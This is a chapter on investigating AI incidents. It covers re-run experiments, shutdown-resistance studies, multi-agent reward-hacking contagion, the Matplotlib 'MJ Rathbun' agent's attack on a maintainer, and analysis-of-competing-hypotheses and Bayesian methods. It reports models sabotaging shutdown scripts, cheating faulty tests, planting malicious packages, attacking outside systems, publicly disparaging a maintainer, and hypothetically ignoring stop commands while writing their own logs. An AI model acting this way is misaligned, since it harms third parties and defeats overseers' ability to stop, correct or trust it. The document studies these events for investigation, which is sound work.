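Restarting a transcript midway keeps everything the model has already done. To find out how often models would get into such trouble from a fresh start, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and ran models through them from the beginning. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action 82% of the time. The newer Opus 5 did so 31% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 did so 33% of the time.

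The AI system that ran these exercises was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would give. The gap between models is more informative, because all of them faced the same kind of pressure. The newer models did not do better in every case. When Anthropic restarted the research model's transcript from just before that model attacked its target's neighbours, Mythos 5.1 held back about three times in four, but Opus 5 almost never did.

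If models behave differently in the same situation, part of the cause is how their developers made them. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's reinforcement learning to find the origin of the model's biased reasoning. The share of training attempts with mild forms of this habit fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% near the end, whereas it should have risen if the rewards had directly taught the habit. However, nothing in training was as severe as the incident, and the company is unsure how closely the mild and severe forms are related.

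One pattern more closely resembled the incident. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training attempts, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by writing that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these attempts were at computer-use tasks that a flaw had made impossible to solve as intended. The model was right that the websites in those tasks were simulated. Anthropic suggests that so much training in simulations may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

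A developer can also apply the but-for test to training, by starting two versions from the same half-trained model and changing what comes next. Anthropic did this to compare the released Mythos 5 with a version that had more practice at accepting failure. Their shared starting point scored about 5.2 for biased reasoning. Both versions improved on that, but the one with more practice improved about twice as much. This is the best evidence that leaving out tasks that give this practice contributed to the problem. However, when Anthropic first dropped those tasks, it also began penalising unnecessary questions to the user, so the two original versions of Mythos 5 differed in more than one way, and the company found no single root cause.

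Anthropic changed training more drastically in a test based on the attack on Hugging Face. It used a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to be more willing to cheat its scoring rules, which researchers call reward hacking. In a simplified simulation, this variant attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other models never did. Rewarding cheating can be enough to produce such an attack. This result gives investigators a reason to examine how OpenAI trained its agents, but it can't show that OpenAI's training had the same fault.

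### Why some models resisted being shut down

In 2025, two groups of researchers used experiments like these to test rival explanations for the same behaviour. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, had given models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (July 2025), OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sabotaged it at least sometimes even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown.

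The models might have had some drive to survive. They might have been unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Or training might have taught them to finish tasks even when that meant disobeying instructions.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), the Google DeepMind researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argued that unclear instructions caused the shutdown resistance. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro in which the model had to run a command to get its next problem, knowing this would trigger the shutdown. It ran the command at once in 7% of runs. When the prompt warned it in advance and told it to comply, the rate rose to 84%. When the prompt also said that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else, the model complied in all 1,000 runs.

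They then tried to provoke a survival drive by telling the model that it would be wiped and replaced. It still complied every time, as it did when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers and obeying no longer interrupted the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave the same results in 500 runs of each test. A total of 1,000 runs without resistance can't establish that the resistance rate is zero, but it makes a true rate above about 0.3% unlikely.

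However, the wording that achieved full compliance changed two things. It specified which instruction took priority, and it told the model to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes treated stopping as the way to accept a shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than running the command immediately as a failure, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearing up this misunderstanding.

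Palisade had also been testing clearer prompts, with less success. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". All the models tested resisted more when told that they would never run again. This might suggest a survival drive, although Palisade thought the models probably recognised the situation as fiction. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's own test, Palisade's prompts also worked less well than theirs.

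Palisade answered its critics with further tests in October 2025. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade told models that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". This reduced resistance in most models, but Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade concluded that unclear instructions could not fully explain the resistance, and thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning that taught some models to put completing tasks before following instructions.

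The two positions are closer than they look. Clear instructions ended the resistance in DeepMind's test, so the unclear ones were a but-for cause there, though not necessarily the only one. A commenter on the DeepMind post similarly suggested that the models still reason that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, but give more weight to an explicit order. Palisade's explanation is consistent with this and with Grok 4's behavior. To test Palisade's explanation properly, a developer would have to train two versions of a model with different rewards and compare them, as Anthropic did for biased reasoning.

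### What experiments on other agents can add

An investigator who can't re-run an incident may still learn from experiments on similar agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents copy one another's cheating, using 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report a problem they could not solve properly. In most experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work.

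In teams where live teammates produced the record, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The formula would give a probability of necessity of 0.96. But nobody had assigned those agents to see a cheat, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its teammates to cheat too. When Vaid controlled what the record contained, one accepted cheat raised cheating by the same model from 44% to 96%, which gives a probability of only 0.54. That is still a large effect, but the figures from live teams would have greatly overstated it.

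Other experiments changed only a line or a label. Adding a statement that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission, while the cheat shows agents a method that works. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, and 82% did when it was shown as accepted.

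METR concluded that impossible tasks had led agents in the attack on Hugging Face to look for ways to cheat, and so to the message board. In Vaid's experiments, the main model cheated only 7% of the time when it faced a problem alone. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Seeing other agents' work can therefore increase cheating much more than an impossible task does alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents in the attack, was among the models that cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

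An investigator can use general results like these to decide which conditions to look for and which records to request, such as who had read a post before joining in and whether anyone had objected by then. The results can't establish why a particular agent acted as it did in July 2026. Models also differ too much for an average to represent the one involved. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, saw the same accepted cheats and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

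### When a re-run misleads or is impossible

The reliability of a re-run depends on how accurately it imitates the original surroundings. In its longer re-runs, Anthropic had a Claude model invent the responses of websites and programs, and a wrong detail could change what the tested model did next. AI graders decided whether the tested model had acted harmfully. A grader that is too strict will inflate the rate of harmful behavior in every condition, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

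Re-runs are harder to interpret when the model suspects a test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply, and in 89% of the failures when the prompt had warned it in advance. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, the model correctly treated its situation as fake in some way in every run with a severely harmful action. Suspicion may make one model reckless because nobody can get hurt, and another careful because someone is watching, so an investigator can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* says that such experiments mostly prove that a model can behave in some way, and reveal less about when and why it does.

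The model's earlier conduct can also distort the results. A model restarted halfway through an attack has a long record of attacking in its context, and may continue partly for that reason. If changing a condition makes no difference at that point, the condition may still have mattered at the start. Re-running from several points helps, but the sessions in the Claude incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so repeating a full session hundreds of times would be expensive.

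Sometimes the model is no longer available. METR reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the unreleased model behind most of it. Restricting it was sensible, but it meant that METR could not test its own conclusion about impossible tasks by giving the same model only tasks it could solve. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved and trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. The encryption suggests that OpenAI still has the model, so supervised runs in a sealed environment may be possible later. The retailer can be less sure that its model will be kept, because developers routinely retire old versions. Its investigator should ask the developer to preserve the exact version and the settings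 it ran under, without waiting for agreement on what to test.

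## Analysis of competing hypotheses

When nobody can re-run an incident, investigators have to choose between explanations using the evidence they already have. Most people start with the explanation that looks likeliest and check whether the evidence fits it, but the same evidence often fits other explanations equally well. If the retailer's managers suspect that the software dropped the engineer's instruction, they will notice that the session was long and that the software shortened its history before the deletion. Both facts would still be true if the instruction had survived and the agent had ignored it.

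Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. He published the method in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In the chapter on ACH, he describes analysts as "satisficing", or settling for the first explanation that seems good enough. Analysts using ACH instead list every reasonable explanation at the start and test them all against each piece of evidence.

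The method spread after two intelligence failures, over the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Iraq's supposed weapons. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) recount in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that a 2004 law required US intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. A 2009 US government handbook recommends ACH as one of only nine techniques and describes it as highly effective without citing evidence.

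### Heuer's eight steps

1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from people who have different perspectives.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and judge how well each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and move evidence that doesn't help to separate them to another list.
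5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove each hypothesis.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
8. Say what later observations would change the conclusion.

The third step differs most from what people do naturally. The investigator works across a row, checking how well one item of evidence fits every hypothesis, before looking at any hypothesis as a whole. This shows the item's diagnosticity, which is how well it distinguishes between the hypotheses. In Heuer's example, a doctor can tell from a fever that a patient is ill, but the fever does little to identify the illness. In the retailer's case, the delete command in the database's log is certain but has no diagnosticity, because every explanation includes it. A saved copy of the text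 the model received, with the engineer's instruction still in it, would nearly rule out one explanation.

In the fifth step, the investigator works down the columns. Heuer generally prefers the hypothesis with the fewest contradictions, even if a rival has more facts in its favour. He reasons that anyone can list many facts that fit a reasonable hypothesis, but a single solid fact that contradicts it may be enough to reject it. Some items of evidence matter more than others, so Heuer calls a ranking by the number of contradictions "only a rough ranking" and leaves the final judgement to the analyst.

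### Disputed testimony, deception and missing evidence

Suppose the software firm insists that the engineer's instruction was still in the agent's history. The investigator should enter "the firm says the instruction was still there", not "the instruction was still there", because everyone can accept that the firm said it. How much the statement matters depends on whether the firm would have said something else if the instruction had been lost. A firm has every reason to deny a fault whether or not its product has one, so the denial hardly helps distinguish the two hypotheses. An admission that the software had lost the instruction would distinguish them well, because a firm with a sound product would be very unlikely to make it.

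Heuer treats a witness the same way in his sample matrix, which uses invented evidence to assess whether Iraq would retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He marks Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation as consistent with every hypothesis, because Saddam might not do what he said. Where deception is a serious possibility, Heuer suggests also noting how easily someone could have faked or hidden each item of evidence, and who had a reason to.

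Deception can also be a hypothesis. A well-planned deception would leave few signs, yet investigators are tempted to drop the hypothesis when they find none. Heuer therefore separates unproven hypotheses, which have no evidence for them, from disproved ones, which have evidence against them, and keeps the unproven ones in the matrix. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 after US intelligence agencies had seen no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer thinks the agencies should have considered the hypothesis that India was hiding its preparations for a test.

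Before giving weight to missing evidence, an investigator has to ask whether it would have been visible if the hypothesis were true. The retailer's programmer, who cannot speak freely, would stay silent whether or not the software loses instructions, so the silence has no diagnostic value. If the software automatically records every time the history is shortened, and there is no such record for that afternoon, its absence is strong evidence against the theory that shortening caused the deletion.

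### A matrix for the Matplotlib attack

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an account named "MJ Rathbun" on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described at the time. MJ Rathbun was apparently an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on the internet with little supervision.

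A person claiming to be the agent's operator later published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces much of it. The operator called the agent a "social experiment" and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. Between these two denials, the operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". This is probably a slip for "did not", but an investigator should record it as written and ask the operator about it.

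The operator also released SOUL.md, the file containing the agent's standing instructions. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to let humans "bully or intimidate" it, but also not to be an "asshole". The statement appeared on the agent's own blog, so its writer presumably controlled the agent's accounts. This helps to identify the witness but doesn't show that the witness is honest.

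Four hypotheses cover the main possibilities:

- **Unprompted:** nobody ordered the attack, and nothing the operator had written made it likely. The agent may have made its own instructions more combative, because OpenClaw lets agents edit them.
- **Ordered:** the operator told the agent to attack, or approved the post in advance.
- **Primed:** nobody ordered the attack, but the operator's standing instructions made it likely.
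- **Posed:** a person wrote the post, perhaps with a chatbot's help, and pretended to be an agent.

| Evidence | Unprompted | Ordered | Primed | Posed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account was active day and night for 59 hours and posted the attack 8 hours in | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against |
| The maintainer says the attack followed the rejection, and thinks the agent acted on its own | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
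| The anonymous operator denies ordering or reading the post | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The anonymous operator released combative instructions | Weakly against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The agent apologised and attacked nobody else | Fits | Weakly against | Fits | Weakly against |
| Nobody has released the operator's messages to the agent | Weakly against | Fits | Weakly against | Fits |

The activity record is the strongest evidence, and it doesn't depend on testimony. Shambaugh compiled it from GitHub's public data, which show that the account was active at regular intervals from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. One person could hardly have done that by hand. A person could have written a program to do it, but that comes close to running an agent. The record cannot show whether the operator sent the agent a message during those hours.

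Shambaugh is a credible witness, but could see only what came out of the account. The opinion that the agent acted on its own is an inference from the other evidence, so it has no diagnosticity of its own. Even this simple testimony needed checking at its source. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that Ars Technica, a technology news site, published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article. An investigator who relied on the original article would have recorded the made-up quotations as testimony.

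The operator's denial is consistent with every hypothesis. An operator would deny ordering the attack whether or not they had done so, and a person posing as an agent would have to deny it to keep up the pretence. If the investigator had entered "the operator did not order the attack" as a fact, they would have eliminated two hypotheses on the word of one anonymous person with a reason to lie.

The published instructions are more informative. An operator whose instructions were harmless would have little reason to publish combative ones, but one who ordered the attack might publish them to blame the agent's personality. The instructions count only weakly against the hypothesis that the agent acted unprompted, because the agent may have written some of them. The operator claimed not to know when the line "Don't stand down" first appeared. Other lines look more human, such as the misspelled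 "Your a scientific programming God!"

Shambaugh thinks the apology and the lack of further attacks don't fit someone who was trolling. But they would fit an operator who ordered one attack in anger and then regretted it, so they are only weak evidence that the operator didn't order it. The missing messages suggest that the operator did, because publishing harmless messages could have cleared their name, although it might also have revealed who they were.

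By Heuer's rule, the ordered and primed hypotheses tie for first, with one weak item against each. The unprompted hypothesis has two weak items against it, and the posed hypothesis comes last. If investigators believe the operator, they can rule out an order, and the primed hypothesis is the best explanation. If the operator is lying, the instructions may also be invented, so they no longer count against the unprompted hypothesis. The unprompted, ordered and primed hypotheses then each have one weak item against them, and the evidence doesn't favor any of the three.

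The conclusion that software was running the account holds whether or not the operator is honest. So does the fact that the agent remained active for days after the attack.

Shambaugh is more confident, and gives a 75% chance that nobody ordered the attack, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. Some of the reasons don't depend on the operator's word. For example, nobody had much reason to expect that the post would attract attention, which makes a publicity stunt less likely. But several others do, including the denial and the instructions. Shambaugh also counts as evidence that the operator's copy of SOUL.md matches one in a post on the agent's blog, although the operator could have written both. Without this evidence, 75% looks somewhat high. Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator's whole account may be made up.

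The low figure for a person posing as an agent is easier to defend, though this does happen. Shambaugh cites a study from Tsinghua University estimating that humans were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents. Shambaugh also noted, in favour of this hypothesis, that no agent had launched such an attack before. That point is weaker now, because 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar case, in which an agent published angry posts after Wikipedia's editors banned it. However, someone could have prompted that agent too.

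Based on the matrix, the most useful evidence to look for next would be the operator's messages from the 8 hours before the attack and dated versions of SOUL.md. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked for the file's history and asked anyone claiming to be the agent's operator to prove it by posting an agreed code from one of the agent's accounts. The companies whose models the agent used may hold some of the messages, but the operator switched between several providers, so no single company has them all. Investigators could also run agents with the published instructions to see how often they attack someone who rejects their code.

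### What the experiments found

In 2000, Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, tested the method against less formal approaches and found that it had significant advantages, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). Most later experiments have been less favourable.

In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues gave 24 people evidence in stages. The early evidence favoured one hypothesis, and some of the later evidence supported another. They measured bias by how strongly a person's confidence in the first hypothesis predicted that they would read later evidence in its favour. According to *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), ACH reduced this bias in people with no experience of analysis, but not in experienced analysts, who had been less biased to begin with. It did not seem to make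 either group more willing to switch hypotheses. The experiment is only suggestive because it had so few participants, and some of them already knew ACH and may have used it when they were not supposed to.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel ran a larger test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to take the organisation's half-day course in ACH and then use it, while the others worked however they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, such as his age and the languages he spoke. The analysts knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe and what share of the population each tribe made up. They could calculate from these figures that the man most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

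| Result | Used ACH | Used any approach |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the tribes' sizes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered the diagnosticity of the evidence | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

Training changed how the analysts worked but did not make them noticeably more accurate. Both groups chose correctly only slightly more often than the one time in four expected from guessing. Many of the trained analysts also departed from the method. Only five of them based their choice solely on the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides.

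The analysts also estimated the probability of each tribe, and Mandel and colleagues analysed those estimates. The ACH group was better at judging which facts were useful, but the other group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. A statistical correction helped far more than the training did. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. An investigation team could copy part of this with little effort by having its members write down their own probabilities before they discuss the case.

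This experiment tested only part of what an incident investigator needs. It supplied the hypotheses, so ACH could not help anyone think of one they had missed. The story also said the captive had taken a truth serum, which removed any risk of deception. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one. That is reasonable for the scoring but less convincing for listing hypotheses, because people investigating a real incident can easily overlook the true explanation.

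Karvetski and Mandel (2023) later tested ACH on uncertain evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They noted that earlier studies had given people figures they could assume to be accurate. Martha Whitesmith tested whether ACH reduced confirmation bias among people working on an intelligence problem, and found no reliable improvement. Enide Maegherman and colleagues tried it on legal decisions, which are closer to deciding who or what caused an incident.

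The fullest assessment is Wilcox and Mandel's *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), which covers seven articles and six experiments. It concludes that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgements and may make them worse, although parts of it might help. It advises intelligence agencies not to make ACH or training in it compulsory. Mandel helped to run several of the experiments it reviews, so further tests by other researchers would be valuable. Even so, an investigator's use of ACH is not a reason to give a finding extra weight.

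### Whether the matrix is a useful record

Defenders of the method also have an argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. Heuer points out that a matrix leaves an audit trail, showing what evidence the analyst used and how they interpreted it. People who reach different conclusions can find the exact cell they disagree about. In a dispute over an AI incident, the company and its critics could each fill in the same matrix. Someone who thinks Rathbun's operator ordered the attack might accept every row above except the one about the apology, and the two sides could then argue about that row.

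An audit trail is useful only if it records how the analyst reached the conclusion. Of the 25 British analysts who used ACH, only 16 reached a final conclusion that matched their revised matrix, and only one scored the evidence consistently from one item to the next. Analysts rate how "consistent" an item is with a hypothesis, but the method has no definition of the word, so two analysts may enter the same rating and mean different things. A reader can still see when a conclusion doesn't follow from the matrix, which is harder with an essay.

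A shared matrix doesn't remove bias from a team. In 2008, Gregorio Convertino and colleagues had nine groups of three students use a collaborative version of ACH. Dhami and colleagues report that bias persisted in every group and was stronger in those whose members had started with similar beliefs. In another study, with 20 students, adding written arguments to the matrix made the reasoning more complete and easier to repeat. An investigator who uses ACH should therefore write a sentence explaining each important cell, and include someone on the team who favours a different hypothesis.

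### Faults in the scoring

Counting only the evidence against a hypothesis can give absurd results. Mandel and colleagues illustrate this with two hypotheses, each rated against five items of evidence on a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The first hypothesis is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the second 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Because only the negative ratings count, the second ranks higher, with a total of −1 against −2, although almost nothing supports it.

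They suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute general laws but never prove them. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but one fact can seldom refute a claim about a single event, such as "the operator ordered the attack". Heuer's instruction to use judgement reduces this problem, but it doesn't help if an investigator simply adds up the scores.

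The scoring also treats every row as separate evidence. Suppose an investigator trusted Rathbun's operator and gave separate rows to the denial, the claim to have sent only short messages, and the claim not to have read the post. All three would count against the hypothesis that the operator ordered the post, but a single decision to lie could explain them all. The simplest protection is to group the items that would all become doubtful if one source proved false, and count each group once.

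The matrix also fails to account for how probable each hypothesis was before the evidence was considered. In the tribes example, the 12 facts alone make the Acanda the most likely tribe, at 36%, with the Conda second at 33%. But the Acanda make up only 5% of the population and the Conda 30%. Taking that into account lowers the probability for the Acanda to 8% and raises it for the Conda to 46%. In an AI incident, the investigator would need to know how often agents attack people unprompted and how often operators tell them to, but nobody has good figures for either. Bayesian methods at least require the investigator to write down an estimate.

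The result can also depend on how the investigator divides the hypotheses. In the Matplotlib matrix, the apology counts weakly against the hypothesis that the operator ordered the attack. An investigator could split that hypothesis into two versions, one in which the operator ordered the attack as a troll and one in which the operator ordered it in anger and soon regretted it. The apology fits the second version, so nothing in the matrix counts against that version, and by Heuer's rule it becomes the most likely explanation. Yet it can't be more probable than the original hypothesis, which already included it.

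Intuitive judgements have a similar weakness. Two of the four tribes were hostile, and the British analysts also estimated the overall chance that the captive was hostile. In both groups, analysts tended to give the parts of a category a higher total probability than the category as a whole, and ACH did not correct this. An investigator can check for the problem by describing all the hypotheses in similar detail, then merging and splitting some of them to see whether the same one still comes first.

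## Bayesian reconstruction

Two investigators can fill in a hypothesis matrix identically and still disagree about what it adds up to, because "weakly against" has no fixed size. Bayesian reconstruction uses probabilities instead, and the investigator revises them for each piece of evidence with a rule that bears the name of the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

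Odds compare two hypotheses, so odds of 3 to 1 mean that one is three times as probable as the other. The prior odds are the odds before the investigator considers a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. A ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If no third explanation is possible, odds of *O* to 1 correspond to a probability of *O*/(1 + *O*), so 3 to 1 is 75%.

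A rare observation can be useless as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a prosecutor who argues that a couple abused their child because the child rocks back and forth, which only 3% of non-abused children do. If 3% of abused children also rock, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

It is also easy to confuse the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose a monitor flags every run in which an agent commits sabotage, and 5% of honest runs. If only one run in 100 is sabotage, a flagged run is about 17% likely to be sabotage, because honest runs are so common that most flags are false alarms. Someone who commits the fallacy would put the figure at 95%, because the monitor flags only 5%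 of honest runs.

### What a witness's word is worth

For testimony, the investigator asks how likely the witness would be to make this statement if it were true, and how likely if it were false. These likelihoods quantify the earlier point that a software firm's denial of a fault is much weaker evidence than an admission. Suppose a firm with a sound product would deny a fault 99 times in 100 and admit to one once in 1,000, while a firm with a faulty product would deny the fault 90 times in 100 and admit it the other 10. A denial then favours a sound product by a ratio of only 1.1, while an admission favours a fault by a ratio of 100.

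Lawyers call such an admission a statement against interest. It is strong evidence only if it harms the witness's interests. A firm might admit to a small bug to draw attention away from its decision to skip testing, and an investigator should then use a much lower likelihood ratio.

The silence of the retailer's programmer has a likelihood ratio of 1. But if the firm released every other employee from the confidentiality agreement, its decision not to release the programmer would be evidence.

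Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016) explains how the evidence scholar David Schum divided a witness's credibility into veracity, objectivity and observational sensitivity. An engineer who says that an agent received a command may be lying, may be assuming it because that is what normally happens, or may have misread a screen. An investigator can look for a motive to lie, ask what the engineer actually saw, and check whether the screen was clear. Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues used a simpler model in *Can a Bayes' Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies*, separating a witness's trustworthiness from their access to accurate information. The model fitted people's judgements of guilt well in two studies, so this way of thinking is fairly natural.

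Testimony often bears on the disputed fact only indirectly, which *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* calls cascaded inference. Suppose a status light turns green 90% of the time when a command arrives and 30% of the time when it does not. Seeing the green light is then evidence that a command arrived, with a likelihood ratio of 3. But the investigator has only a witness, who would report a green light 95% of the time if it was green and 20% of the time if it was not. The likelihood ratio for the witness's report is about 2.1, because it reflects possible errors by both the witness and the light.

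An improbable claim does not always make a witness less credible. McGrew points out in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a claim may be improbable only because it is specific, like a report of the winning number in a fair lottery. If an engineer says that an agent deleted 4,212 files, that exact number was very unlikely beforehand, but so was every other number. McGrew adds that when a surprising claim does make a witness less credible, an independent witness who agrees can restore some of that credibility.

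### Agreement between witnesses

Suppose an engineer has a 95% chance of saying that a command arrived if it did, and a 60% chance of saying so if it did not. The likelihood ratio for that statement is only 1.6. If ten such engineers independently said the command arrived, the investigator could multiply their ratios to get a combined ratio of about 99. If nine of them were repeating what the first had told them, the combined ratio would still be 1.6.

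In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann describe coherence as a property that increases our confidence in a set of reports when they come from independent and partly reliable sources. Independent witnesses are unlikely to agree on a false story, because each would have to make the same mistake separately. Colleagues can agree on one because they share a mistake or because they met and decided what to say.

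Honest colleagues can make the same mistake without discussing it. Suppose all ten engineers had read the same status screen, which always reports delivery when a command arrives but also reports it a fifth of the time when the command doesn't arrive. Even if they all describe the screen perfectly, their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 5. According to Claveau, Bovens and Hartmann hold that evidence is varied to the extent that its sources don't share reasons for being unreliable. An investigator can apply this idea by listing what the witnesses have in common, such as an employer, a lawyer, a chat channel or a screen.

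In a 1964 robbery case in Los Angeles, a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of several features of the suspects, including a beard and a moustache, as if they were independent, and calculated that only one couple in 12 million would match. The jury convicted, but California's Supreme Court reversed the verdict, partly because men with beards often have moustaches, so the features were not independent.

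Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, cites proofs that under certain conditions, agreement between witnesses cannot make a claim more probable, even if the witnesses are independent. In the simplest case, two witnesses' statements each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so their combined ratio is also 1. But *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that such results don't apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. If two former employees who have never met both recall that the stop button was greyed out for about a minute, they are unlikely to have invented that detail separately. The investigator still has to establish that they had no contact and had not read the same account.

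### Did the stop command reach the agent?

In a hypothetical case, an engineer presses a stop button while an agent is deleting files, but the agent keeps deleting them. If the stop command reached the agent, investigators would suspect that the agent ignored it; otherwise, the fault was in the delivery of the command.

The engineer says the command arrived, but would probably say so anyway, since a failed delivery might mean that the engineer had set up the button wrongly. The vendor of the agent software says the command did not arrive. The vendor also has a motive, because an agent that ignores a stop command would hurt its business more than a customer's network fault. A log records that the agent received the command. Before weighing this evidence, the investigator has no reason to favour either side and sets the prior odds at 1 to 1.

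| Evidence | Probability if the command arrived | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Odds of arrival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer says it arrived | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Vendor says it did not | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 1.17 |
| Log records its receipt | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 18.7 |

Odds of 18.7 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 95% that the command arrived. The accounts of the two witnesses with a stake in the outcome nearly cancel out, and without the log the probability would be 54%.

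Suppose the agent could have written the log itself, for example through a script it had set up to record acknowledgements automatically. If the log would then record a receipt 40% of the time when no command had arrived, its likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 2, and the odds fall to 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70%. The investigator will therefore learn more by checking who could write to the log than by interviewing the engineer and the vendor again.

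### Networks and ranges

A Bayesian network represents a case as a diagram. Each circle, or node, stands for something that may be true or false, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. For each node, the investigator fills in a table listing how probable it is under each combination of true and false for the nodes that point to it. Software then calculates how evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others.

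In the stop-command case, arrows run from "the command arrived" to the engineer's statement, the vendor's statement and the log entry. Another arrow runs from "the agent could write to the log" to the log entry. If the engineer had read the log before making the statement, the network would also need an arrow from the log entry to the engineer's statement, and that statement would add little or nothing to the evidence from the log.

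If the investigator assumes a 50% chance that the agent could write to the log, the network gives an 81% probability that the command arrived. The log entry also raises the probability that the agent could write to the log, from 50% to about 58%, because a log the agent can write to is more likely to record a receipt. If the investigator later finds that only an administrator could change the log and enters that fact, the probability that the command arrived returns to 95%.

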